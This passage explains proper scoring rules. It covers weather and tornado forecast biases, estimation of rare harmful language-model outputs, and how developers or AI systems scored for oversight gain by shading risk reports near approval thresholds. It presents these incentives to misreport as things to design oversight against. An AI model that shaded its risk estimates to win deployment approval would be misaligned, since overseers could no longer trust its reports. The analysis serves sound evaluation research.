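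The weight must therefore attach to levels of damage chosen beforehand, not to the cases that turned out badly. If the evaluator multiplied each year's whole score by a weight that depended on actual damage, quiet years would count for little or nothing, and the alarmist would escape most of the penalty for overestimating damage in those years. A heavier penalty for missed disasters has the same fault in the yes-or-no case. When the weight w(z) depends only on the damage level z, every year contributes to the score for every level, and the total stays proper.

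Lerch and colleagues tested the method on their three forecasters, giving weight only to levels above 1.64, which only 5% of outcomes exceed. The perfect forecaster still came first with a score of 0.018, where lower is better. The forecaster who reported the long-run average scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575.

A threshold-weighted score gives severe outcomes more weight, but it doesn't penalize underestimates more than overestimates, because the Brier score inside the integral treats both errors equally. An evaluator who wants both can replace the Brier score with another proper rule for yes-or-no events, such as one of the asymmetric rules that put more weight on low probabilities. Lerch and colleagues describe a version that uses the log score instead.

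Extra weight on extremes also doesn't make it easier to tell which of two forecasters is better. In one of their simulations, outcomes followed a normal distribution, which one forecaster reported correctly while the other reported a distribution with fatter tails. Tests based on the ordinary log score identified the better forecaster more often than tests that concentrated on the far tail. Weighted scores ignore most of the evidence, because performance on ordinary days also helps show how good a forecaster's method is. Caring more about severe outcomes is a reason to use the weights, but evaluators shouldn't expect to reach a verdict sooner.

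### Rain that didn't fall

Weather records also show forecasters overestimating the chance of bad weather. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 169,163 rain forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months. The Weather Channel, a television network and website, forecast a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, but it rained 5.5% of those times. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, while it rained 18.0% of the time. The gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points in the rest of the year.

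Most of the bias was at the low end. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were reliable enough to use unadjusted. But someone who would postpone an outdoor event at a 10% chance of rain would have postponed it after seeing a 20% forecast, when the real chance was about 5%. If the true rate is 5.5%, reporting 20% instead raises the expected Brier score from 0.052 to 0.073.

Bickel and Kim suggest that this sort of error came from the way the channel's software set the probabilities. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probabilities to match. The program's cut-off for a dry forecast was 29%, and it seems to have treated all the probabilities below that as nearly equivalent. A broadcaster might prefer this sort of error anyway, because viewers who get soaked complain more than viewers who carried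 an umbrella for nothing.

Humans rarely changed the computer's forecasts for more than six days ahead, but these were flawed too. Eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Its forecasts were 5 percentage points too high on average, and its Brier score was 12% worse than if it had always forecast the average frequency of rain. A record of overestimates is therefore weak evidence that anyone exaggerated on purpose.

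The low-end bias had mostly disappeared a few years later. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third‐Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that between 2008 and 2010, rain followed 17% of the channel's 20% forecasts in the southeastern United States and 16% of those in California and Nevada. These results combine forecasts for different numbers of days ahead, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier same-day figure.

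### Thunderstorm forecasts raised to show an icon

Some of the exaggeration in the Australian forecasts that Loveday and colleagues studied was deliberate policy. Meteorologists capped many thunderstorm probabilities just below 30%, but they raised others. Over most of the tropics in summer, they put the chance of a thunderstorm at 30% or more wherever the chance of rain was above 34%. The public forecast showed a thunderstorm icon at 30%.

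The increases undid some of the improvement from the capping. On the FIRM score with equal weights at 9.5% and 29.5%, the separate outlook that the caps were meant to match had a penalty 0.057 lower than the official probabilities and 0.054 lower than the automated ones. The meteorologists' judgement was clearly better than the automated forecast at these thresholds, but the official probabilities had lost that advantage. Loveday and colleagues didn't test the icon rule separately, but they say it worked against the improvement at 29.5%. Some smoothing of the maps may also account for part of the loss.

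Users who act only above 30% weren't harmed, because raising a forecast to exactly 30% doesn't change their decisions. The official forecasts were significantly better than the automated ones at thresholds from 30% to 53%.

An overall score can also miss a deliberate distortion. If the real chance of a thunderstorm is 20%, reporting 30% adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. It adds 0.19 to the expected FIRM score, because the report is above the 29.5% threshold and the real chance is below it. An evaluator who suspects that forecasters are rounding up to trigger a response should look at the scores for thresholds just below the trigger.

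### Do false alarms cost lives?

Many forecasters fear that people who have heard too many false alarms will ignore a real one. If they are right, overestimating a danger does harm beyond the immediate burden of unnecessary precautions.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, extended the cost-loss model so that the share of users who obey a warning depends on the probability threshold at which forecasters issue it. In their model, a lower threshold means that warnings cover more events, but it also causes more false alarms, so a smaller share of users obey.

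An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI systems, 10 have a 40% chance of an incident, 40 have a 10% chance, 200 have a 2% chance, and the rest are safe. A precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $100 million, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an incident is above 1%. The shares of users who comply are assumptions.

| Warn at or above | Warnings | Incidents covered | False alarm ratio | Saving if all comply | Share who comply | Actual saving |
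|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | 12 | 95% | $950 million | 40% | $380 million |
| 10% | 50 | 8 | 84% | $750 million | 80% | $600 million |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 60% | $390 million | 90% | $351 million |

At these rates of compliance, it is better to warn only when the risk is 10% or more, even though the other 200 precautions would each be worth taking. The lowest threshold would be best if everyone obeyed the warnings. A forecaster who reports 10% for the systems with a 2% risk would defeat the 10% threshold, because users would again receive 250 warnings and most would stop responding.

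Researchers disagree about whether real people behave like this. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Holding other factors constant, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

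But they also found that longer warning times prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. American forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings anyway and missed more tornadoes as a result, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

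Casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people how they had responded to recent warnings or tornadoes in their counties. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take any protective action. Their estimate implies that the odds of acting fell by about 18% for every 10-point rise in the ratio.

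Puzzlingly, people didn't know how common false alarms were. About 74% of American tornado warnings at the time were false alarms, close to Finley's 72%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. A county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict what its residents believed about it, and those beliefs didn't predict whether they took action. If false alarms made people complacent, they did so without people knowing how frequent they were. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

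A later survey in the southeastern United States found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also mostly found no harm from false alarms.

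Experiments can control what people see, though the stakes are lower. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt unnecessarily. Participants made worse decisions both when the false alarm rate was very high and when it was very low. Lowering the rate slightly had no significant effect. The experiment had 354 participants and the effect of false alarms was moderate in size, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

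Adding a probability to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment with a similar choice between paying for protection and risking a loss, also found that probabilities persuaded more people to protect themselves than flat recommendations did. The flat recommendations sounded certain, so people lost more confidence in them after a false alarm. Combining a recommendation with a probability had most of the benefits of both.

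The evidence makes it unsafe to assume that exaggerated warnings are harmless, but it doesn't establish how much harm they do. It supports stating a probability more strongly than it supports any particular false alarm rate. The benefit of stating a probability presumably depends on the number being honest, since attentive users will learn to discount the forecasts of someone who repeatedly reports 20% for a 5% risk.

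### What AI evaluators can't copy

Meteorologists discovered these biases because they had a huge number of comparable outcomes. Bickel and colleagues' later comparison used almost 13 million rain forecasts from two years. With 4,930 forecasts of 20%, chance alone would rarely push the observed frequency outside the range of 18.5% to 21.5%, so a frequency of 5.5% clearly showed exaggeration. With only 50 such forecasts, the range would be roughly 5% to 35%. If incidents followed three of the 50, or 6%, an evaluator couldn't confidently say that the forecaster had exaggerated.

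Measured rates of harmful model outputs are the closest AI equivalent to rain. Serious AI incidents are much less alike, whereas tornadoes are similar from year to year. A person's forecast about one AI system may therefore be little evidence of how well they would judge another with new abilities and different safeguards.

For a catastrophe that has never happened, the first column of Finley's table, which counts events that occurred, would be empty. The hit rate would be undefined, and every warning whose deadline had passed would count as a false alarm. The false alarm ratio would therefore be 100% both for a forecaster who warned once at a well-judged 5% and for one who warned every year at 90%. The Brier and log scores would distinguish between those probabilities, but a forecaster who had always said zero would get the best score.

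AI warnings can also prevent the event they predict. Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado, so forecasters can still check whether it arrived. But if a developer reads a warning and fixes the dangerous system, no incident follows, and a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Evaluators would have to record which warnings led to action, or ask forecasters beforehand for the probability of an incident if nobody acts. They could score those conditional forecasts only when nobody acted.

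## Do asymmetric scores favour honest estimates of rare model failures?

Computers can repeat some AI failures billions of times, so researchers can check an estimate against a measured rate. The main experiments with asymmetric scores in AI use failures of this kind. Algorithms produce the estimates, but people design and choose between the algorithms, and a score can push those people to inflate or deflate the estimates, as it would a forecaster.

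### A benchmark with measured answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built the benchmark. They took three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random text. The task was to estimate how often a model would rate a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. This output is harmless, but rare and easy to detect, so it can stand in for a failure.

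The random text came from eight sources, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish words. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each source to measure the true rates. They then picked 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to estimate such low rates by counting.

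They scored the estimates by Itakura–Saito loss because it is proper and keeps the most common tokens from dominating the average. But many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so they replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other tokens from the same source.

After this adjustment, two methods that search for inputs producing the token had average losses between 1.37 and 1.92, depending on the method and the model. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), instead splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which turns a small sample into a much larger artificial one. Its average losses were between 1.70 and 2.16. Giving every token the same well-chosen estimate had losses between 2.49 and 2.62.

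The adjustment also removed any consistent bias. If a method's estimates were always ten times too high, the formula would divide them by ten. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether an asymmetric score favours methods that overestimate.

### Two estimators trade places

Parulekar and Liu object that the adjustment relies on true rates, which nobody would have for the failures that matter in deployment. They scored unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark, using their SPB loss to keep the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. They also added their own method, GA-AMLS, which approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next.

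QLD's raw estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates were centred closer to the truth but more scattered. The table gives their average losses at α = 1.5, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally when they are off by the same factor, and at α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
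|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had a lower loss than QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and text source, though their average losses were nearly equal for the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD had the lower loss in all 24. The search methods often returned zero, a weakness that Wu and Hilton's adjustment had hidden, so they did far worse than both, with average losses between 84,000 and 540,000 at α = 2.

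The result at α = 1.5 is less secure than the one at α = 2. A token with a true rate of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times, or fewer than 50, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5.

Neither method's raw estimates were good. With α = 2 and a tiny ε, SPB loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito loss, so QLD's winning score of 7.9 on the one-layer model can be compared with the 2.49 that Wu and Hilton got by giving every token the same estimate. At α = 1.5, if true rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, estimating one in ten million for every token would score about 4.6, lower (better) than both methods on all three models. But an earlier version of QLD scored 1.70 after Wu and Hilton's adjustment,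 so its estimates did contain useful information, and the raw comparison mostly measures how much correction each method's estimates need.

### Does the reversal reward exaggeration?

Parulekar and Liu attribute QLD's win at α = 2 to its overestimates, which protect it from the heavy penalty for underestimating. An invented example suggests that this result need not mean the score rewards exaggeration.

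Estimator A gives the exact probability for 99 out of 100 events and a probability 1,000 times too low for the other one. Estimator B gives probabilities ten times too high for all 100. At α = 1.5, A's average loss is 0.59 and B's is 2.96. At α = 2, A's average loss is 9.92 and B's is 1.40, so B scores better even though all its estimates are wrong.

A's designer could multiply every estimate by 11, which would cut A's loss at α = 2 from 9.92 to 2.33. This wouldn't exaggerate the risk if nothing in A's output shows which event is the exception. Whenever A returns a number x, the true rate is x with 99% probability and 1,000x with 1% probability. The average is about 11x, which is what someone who understood A's faults should report. The raw output was usually correct, but it was too low as a statement of belief.

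GA-AMLS has faults of this kind. It relies on a fitted distribution of the model's activations, and if that distribution makes extreme activations too unlikely, some estimates come out far too low. Parulekar and Liu checked 12 tokens in hexadecimal text on the two-layer model. With their standard settings, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. With a normal distribution, which makes extremes rarer still, 11 of the 12 estimates were too low by at least that factor. Repeating the estimates gave nearly the same numbers, so the errors did not come from chance in a single run.

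At α = 2, the score penalized GA-AMLS for real failures. That doesn't make QLD's estimates honest, since its errors come from treating parts of the activations as independent when they aren't, not from any attempt to reflect uncertainty. A fairer comparison would first correct both methods using failures common enough to measure, then score them. The correction might not work for much rarer failures, but a developer could apply it.

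### The honest report of an uncertain rate

The same reasoning applies to a person who is unsure of a rate. Suppose an auditor thinks a model's rate of harmful replies is either one in a million or one in 100, and considers the two equally likely. The probability that the next reply is harmful is then

½ × 0.000001 + ½ × 0.01 ≈ 0.5%.

Suppose an auditor thinks a model's rate of harmful replies is equally likely to be one in a million or 1%. The honest report of an uncertain rate is its mean, so the auditor's belief p is about 0.5%, and every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score for reporting it. A million replies would contain about one harmful reply at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher, an average of about 5,000, which is also what a report of 0.5% implies.

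Many researchers instead measure errors in logarithms, which seems natural when rates range over several powers of ten. The squared error, (ln r − ln q)², is lowest on average when ln r equals the expected value of ln q. The auditor would therefore report 0.01%, halfway between the two rates on a logarithmic scale. That is only 100 harmful replies in a million, a fiftieth of the number the auditor expects.

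| Report | Expected squared error in powers of ten | Expected Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 49.0 |
| 0.5% | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Wu and Hilton reported results for squared error in logarithms, though they noted that it is not a proper scoring rule. The methods ranked the same in every case, but Wu and Hilton had refitted the adjustment for each score, which let them tune every method towards whichever estimate scored best.

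An honestly reported mean is not enough to calculate every probability an evaluator might need. The chance of at least one harmful reply in the next 1,000 is about 50%, because it depends almost entirely on which of the two rates is correct. Someone who treated the mean of 0.5% as a known rate would calculate 99.3%. An evaluator who needs such probabilities should ask the auditor for each possible rate and its probability, or ask directly for the chance of at least one harmful reply.

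### What counts as unbiased?

Confusing the mean with the median affects how researchers describe bias. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to predict risks at the scale of deployment. They measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 test queries was to produce a specified harmful output, then fitted a line to the ten highest values and extrapolated to the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

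The paper measured forecast error in two ways: the absolute difference between predicted and actual probabilities, which mainly reflects errors on large probabilities, and the absolute difference between their logarithms, which reflects errors on small ones. The average log error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50) for the paper's method and 2.4 for a simpler method that assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed. The average absolute differences in probability were all below 0.02, so that measure alone would have made both methods look accurate.

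Jones and colleagues also counted underestimates, which they considered more dangerous than overestimates because a low estimate gives developers a false sense of security. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler one 72%. They describe both as biased, reasoning that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time.

That is the right standard for a median, but not for a mean. Beliefs about rare events usually have a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean above the median. Suppose a forecaster's belief about a rate is lognormal, with about a two-thirds chance that the rate is within a factor of three of the median. The mean the forecaster should honestly report is then 1.8 times the median, and the true rate will be above it only 29% of the time. If the forecaster is less certain, that percentage is lower. The 34% is therefore not evidence that the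 method overestimates risk on average.

Statisticians usually call an estimator unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the truth, but it can still be too low almost every time. Suppose someone counts how often a one-in-a-billion failure occurs in 65,000 samples. The count will be zero in more than 99.99% of attempts, and in the rest the estimate will be about 15,000 times too high. These errors balance exactly, so the method is unbiased, but a developer who used it once would almost certainly conclude there was no risk.

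Some researchers prefer to measure how reliable an estimator is from one run to the next. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report the distance from the truth, in powers of ten, that 95% of repeated estimates fall within. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, this distance averaged 1.2 powers of ten for their method. They chose this measure because a limited number of runs may miss the rare, huge errors that dominate an average.

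The measure treats a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate alike. It also excludes the worst 5% of runs, so an estimator that returned zero in 4% of all runs could still get an excellent result. That may be acceptable for comparing sampling methods, but it would be a serious omission in a safety audit that relied on one run.

Choosing which cases to score can also introduce bias. When Angell and colleagues compared their estimates of harmful replies with the results of 10,000 samples, they left out queries that had produced no harmful reply in those samples, presumably because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A query with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 samples. If it does, its measured rate will be at least one in 10,000, so a perfectly accurate estimate will look at least ten times too low. This is a mild form of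 the forecaster's dilemma, and it favours methods that overestimate the rarest harms.

### Weights that depend on the true rate

SPB loss is proper for a single event, but the adjustments for rarity that Parulekar and Liu make before averaging amount to a further weight:

v(q) = q^(α−2−γ).

A higher γ puts more emphasis on rare events. The suggested values are 0 for comparing methods and overseeing products, 0.5 to 1 for stress tests that focus on the rarest events, and 1 to 2 for catastrophic-risk audits.

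They say the weight "does not create an incentive to misestimate any individual probability" because the weight v(q) is positive and depends on the true rate q, not on the estimate, so the total loss is lowest when every estimate equals its true rate. That is correct, but reaching this minimum requires knowing the true rates. When q is uncertain, so is the weight, and an estimator can lower its expected loss by shifting its estimate towards the values of q at which errors would count most.

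The best report can be worked out directly. From the regret integral, the loss for an event with true rate q changes with the report r at the rate (r − q)w(r), where w is the weight function of the proper rule. Multiplying by v(q) and averaging over the possible values of q gives

w(r) × (r E[v(q)] − E[v(q)q]),

where E means the average under the estimator's belief. This is zero when

r = E[v(q)q] / E[v(q)].

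The function w has dropped out, so neither the asymmetry inside the proper rule nor ε changes the best report. If v is constant, the best report is the mean E[q]. It is above the mean if v rises with q and below the mean if v falls with q.

For a lognormal belief with median m, where the logarithm of the rate has standard deviation σ, the average of qᵏ is mᵏ exp(k²σ²/2). Substituting this into the formula gives a best report of

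m × exp((α − γ − 3/2)σ²).

The honest mean is m × exp(σ²/2). The two are equal only when α − γ = 2, which makes the exponent in v(q) zero and removes the weight.

The next table applies these formulas to several settings within Parulekar and Liu's suggested ranges. One column uses the auditor split evenly between one in a million and one in 100, whose honest report is 0.5%. The other uses an auditor with the factor-of-three uncertainty described above (a lognormal belief with σ = ln 3), whose honest report is 1.8m.

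| Suggested use | α | γ | Best report, evenly split auditor | Best report, lognormal belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods | 1.5 | 0 | 0.01% | m |
| Product oversight | 2 | 0 | 0.5% | 1.8m |
| Stress test of the rarest events | 2 | 1 | 0.0002% | 0.55m |
| Catastrophic-risk audit | 4 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.8m |
| Catastrophic-risk audit | 4 | 1 | 1% | 6.1m |

The setting for stress tests gives rare events extra weight so that people take the rarest failures more seriously, but it rewards understated estimates. An error matters most if the true rate turns out to be tiny, so an uncertain estimator scores best by reporting a rate close to the lowest one it considers plausible. The auditor would report two in a million while believing there is an even chance that the rate is one in 100.

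In catastrophic-risk audits, an asymmetric score can reward either underestimates or overestimates, depending on its parameters. With α = 3 and γ = 2, the best report for the lognormal belief is 0.55m, while with α = 6 and γ = 1 it is 68m. Both settings are within the suggested range. An auditor could reward a report less than a third of the honest one, or one 37 times as high, without realizing that the choice of parameters affects honesty.

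This matters more when the estimator is more uncertain. If it knows the rate to within about 10%, the best report with α = 4 and γ = 1 is only about 1% above the mean of its belief, and Parulekar and Liu's claim is nearly true. Current methods are much less accurate. For GA-AMLS, the standard deviation of the error across tokens was at least 0.7 powers of ten, a factor of five, for every model and text source tested. If the estimator's belief is lognormal and that wide, the best report under the same setting is 13 times the mean.

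The derivation also affects how to interpret the reversal between QLD and GA-AMLS. Moving from α = 1.5 to α = 2 with γ = 0 penalises underestimates more heavily, but it also means that an estimator with a lognormal belief should report the mean instead of the median. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred on the truth in logarithms but include some extreme underestimates, so they suit the median much better than the mean. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the heavier penalty from the effect of the changed target.

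No algorithm in these tests biased its estimates in response to the weight. The weight becomes a problem when a designer uses the weighted score to choose between versions of a method or to tune one. With α = 2 and γ = 1, versions that underestimate uncertain rates will tend to score better, and the designer may believe that this selects for accuracy on the rarest failures.

### Emphasizing rare failures without rewarding bias

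The problem also affects scores other than SPB loss. Like a heavier penalty for disasters, v(q) depends on something the estimator doesn't know when it reports. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a score rewards reporting the mean if and only if it is a Bregman function, and that weighted scores reward other quantities that "adapt to the weighting in peculiar ways".

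The simplest remedy is to drop v(q), which is the same as setting γ to α − 2. The evaluator can still choose any α, but that choice now also sets how much errors on rarer events count. Within this family of rules, only α = 2 weights errors equally at every degree of rarity and also rewards the honest mean. Anyone who wants both has to accept the Itakura–Saito loss's degree of asymmetry.

An evaluator who finds that too restrictive could base the weights on something the estimator already knows. For example, the evaluator could set the weight for each kind of failure in a new model from measured failure rates in an older one. If the evaluator announces those weights beforehand, they no longer depend on the estimator's uncertainty about the new model's rates, so the mean is again the best report for every event.

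*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* recommends that evaluators either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or median, and use a score that suits it.

The paper, published in 2021, also constructs scores that emphasize extreme values while still rewarding honest reports of the quantity requested. For model failures, an evaluator who wants to predict the amount of harm should ask for the mean rate and score it with an unweighted proper rule. One who wants a figure that is equally likely to be too high or too low should ask for the median and score it by absolute error in logarithms, which rewards an honest answer. An evaluator who announced a score such as SPB loss with α = 4 and γ = 1 should not expect to receive means, because a well-informed estimator would inflate its estimates in response.

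## When does a forecaster gain by shading the estimate despite a proper score?

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only for a forecaster who cares about nothing except the score. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves that an AI system scored by one family of proper rules always does best by reporting honestly, but the proof assumes that the system has no incentive other than the score.

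Suppose a campaigner gains from every increase in the reported risk, at a rate of b score points per unit of probability. Raising the report above the belief p adds to the expected penalty at the rate (r − p)w(r), where w is the rule's weight function. The campaigner does best by raising the report until the extra penalty cancels the extra benefit:

(r − p)w(r) = b.

The overstatement is therefore b/w(r), so it is small wherever the weight is large.

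A forecaster might believe the risk is 0.1% and gain 0.0002 score points for each percentage point of risk reported (b = 0.02). The Brier score has a weight of 2 everywhere, so the best report is 0.1% plus 0.02/2, or 1.1%, which is eleven times the belief. The log score has a weight of about 1,000 at such low probabilities, so its best report is about 0.102%.

A developer who wants the risk to look low has a negative b. With b = −0.02, the Brier formula gives −0.9%, so the developer reports zero. Under the log score the best report is about 0.098%. The Brier reports of zero lose more information than the inflated ones. A reader who knows b can correct an inflated report by subtracting one percentage point, but can't recover the estimate behind a zero, because every developer who believes the risk is below 1% reports zero.

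A heavy weight near zero therefore discourages forecasters from shading small probabilities up or down, so it is useful even to an evaluator who does not want to penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

But part of the difference between the two scores is only a matter of units. Multiplying the Brier score by 100 leaves it proper but makes it count 100 times as much against the outside benefit. To compare rules fairly, an evaluator has to put them on a common scale. One way is to multiply each rule by a constant so that a forecaster who believes 0.1% but reports 1% has the same regret under all of them. To match the log score, the Brier score has to be multiplied by 83 and the Itakura–Saito loss, with weight 1/c², divided by 208.

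| Rule | Report, b = 0.02 | Report, b = −0.02 | Rescaled, b = 0.02 | Rescaled, b = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.1% | 0 | 0.112% | 0.088% |
| Log | 0.102% | 0.098% | 0.102% | 0.098% |
| Itakura–Saito | 0.100002% | 0.099998% | 0.1004% | 0.0996% |

The order stays the same after rescaling, but the differences are much smaller. The table doesn't show that the rescaled Itakura–Saito loss has a weakness, which is that it puts very little weight on high probabilities. If b doubles to 0.04, the campaigner does best by reporting 100% instead of 0.1%, which gains 0.04 and adds only 0.028 to the expected loss. The same stake moves the report to 0.124% under the rescaled Brier score and 0.104% under the log score. When outside stakes are large, the evaluator needs a score that also puts some weight on high probabilities.

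Small amounts of shading are also hard to detect and add little to the expected penalty. The campaigner who reports 1.1% under the ordinary Brier score adds only 0.0001. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that the number of outcomes needed to detect an overstatement grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one half as large takes four times as many outcomes.

### Charging for the decision

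Often, a developer is allowed to deploy a system only if the reported risk is below some limit. Slightly changing an estimate that is far from the limit doesn't affect this permission, but slightly lowering one that is just above the limit can gain the developer the full benefit of deployment.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance is low and rent a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the true chance is just below the mayor's threshold, a slight exaggeration barely lowers the forecaster's expected score and gets the relative a booking.

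Boutilier proposes deducting from the forecaster's score whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. He proves that a payment scheme gives such a forecaster no reason to misreport if and only if it equals an ordinary proper score minus that gain. If permission to deploy is worth 0.0016 score points to a developer, the evaluator deducts 0.0016 points whenever it grants permission. The deduction cancels the developer's gain from approval, so only the proper score affects the report.

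The developer may refuse to forecast if the charge makes it expect to lose by taking part. To guarantee participation, the evaluator may have to offer as much as the expert could gain from one decision rather than another. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing experts whose interests in the decision match the decision maker's or are small compared with them.

The evaluator also has to know how much the decision is worth to the expert. If it knows this only to within a range of width δ, it can deduct the bottom of the range from the expert's score, and under the Brier score the expert will then shade by at most √δ. A range 0.0004 points wide allows shading of up to two percentage points. Boutilier notes that such misreports happen only near the threshold, where the decision maker is almost indifferent. They should therefore do little harm to the decision, but two percentage points is a large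 error in a published estimate of a 1% risk.

Keeping the threshold secret helps a little, because the expert can no longer tell exactly how far to shade the estimate. But an expert who can roughly guess the threshold still has an incentive to shade.

### Setting a stricter bar

An approver often can't charge for approval, because somebody else designed the score or because an AI system has no money to pay with. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that in this case the approver's best rule always makes some reports dishonest. If the chance of approval changed linearly with the report, it would shift everyone's report without separating safe systems from dangerous ones. Separating them requires the chance of approval to change sharply at some point, which gives developers on the wrong side of that point a reason to shade their estimates.

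An approver can predict how far a developer will shade its estimate and set the approval threshold to compensate. Suppose the approver wants to allow systems with a failure risk of up to 5%, the developer faces a Brier score, and approval is worth 0.0016 score points to the developer. Reporting a risk of r when the developer believes it is p worsens the expected score by (r − p)², so the developer will shade by up to √0.0016, or four percentage points, to get approval. The approver must therefore set the threshold at a reported risk of 1%, which is the lowest a developer who believes the risk is 5% will report.

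| Belief | Report with the bar at 5% | Result | Report with the bar at 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | approved | 0.5% | approved |
| 3% | 3% | approved | 1% | approved |
| 6% | 5% | approved | 6% | refused |
| 8% | 5% | approved | 8% | refused |
| 10% | 10% | refused | 10% | refused |

With the obvious bar of 5%, every developer who believes the risk is below 9% gets approval. With a bar of 1%, a developer who believes the risk is 5% is indifferent between reporting honestly and shading, and those who believe it is higher prefer to report honestly and be refused. The approvals are then the same as if the approver knew what each developer believed.

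The bar for approval need not be sharp. In this example, the chance of approval could rise steadily from zero at a reported risk of 3% to certainty at 1%, with the same result. Any more gradual rise would cause some errors, though Lovén and Tarkoma show that a slightly gentler slope does very little harm.

To set the bar, the approver must know the scoring rule, the true limit and how much approval is worth to the developer relative to the score, but not how many systems are dangerous. The value of approval is the hardest of the three to find out. If it is 0.0025, the bar of 1% lets through developers who believe the risk is as high as 6%. If it is 0.0009, the bar blocks everyone who believes the risk is above 4%, including some who should pass. Developers differ in how much they want to deploy, so a single bar will usually be wrong for some of them.

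There may also be no approval threshold strict enough to exclude developers who believe the risk is above 5%. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 5% and reports zero raises their expected penalty by only 0.0025. If approval is worth 0.01, developers who believe anything up to 10% will report zero, and the approver can't require a lower report. Approving a random quarter of the zero reports would cut the value of reporting zero to 0.0025 and restore the 5% limit, but three quarters of the acceptable systems would not get approval. A better remedy is to give the score more weight relative to approval. Under the log score, reporting zero for a risk believed to be positive has an infinite expected penalty, so a strict enough threshold always exists. For the 5% limit, it would be about 3.9% when approval is worth 0.0016 log-score points and 2.5% when it is worth 0.01.

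A stricter approval threshold corrects the decision but not the reports. Everyone who believes the risk is between 1% and 5% reports 1%, so an insurer who bases premiums on the reports will charge most of them too little. Averaging the reports doesn't help, because the errors are all underestimates. Lovén and Tarkoma conclude that an approver who only needs to say yes or no gains nothing by paying for honest reports, but anyone who uses the number itself needs something like Boutilier's charge.

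### Asking what to do

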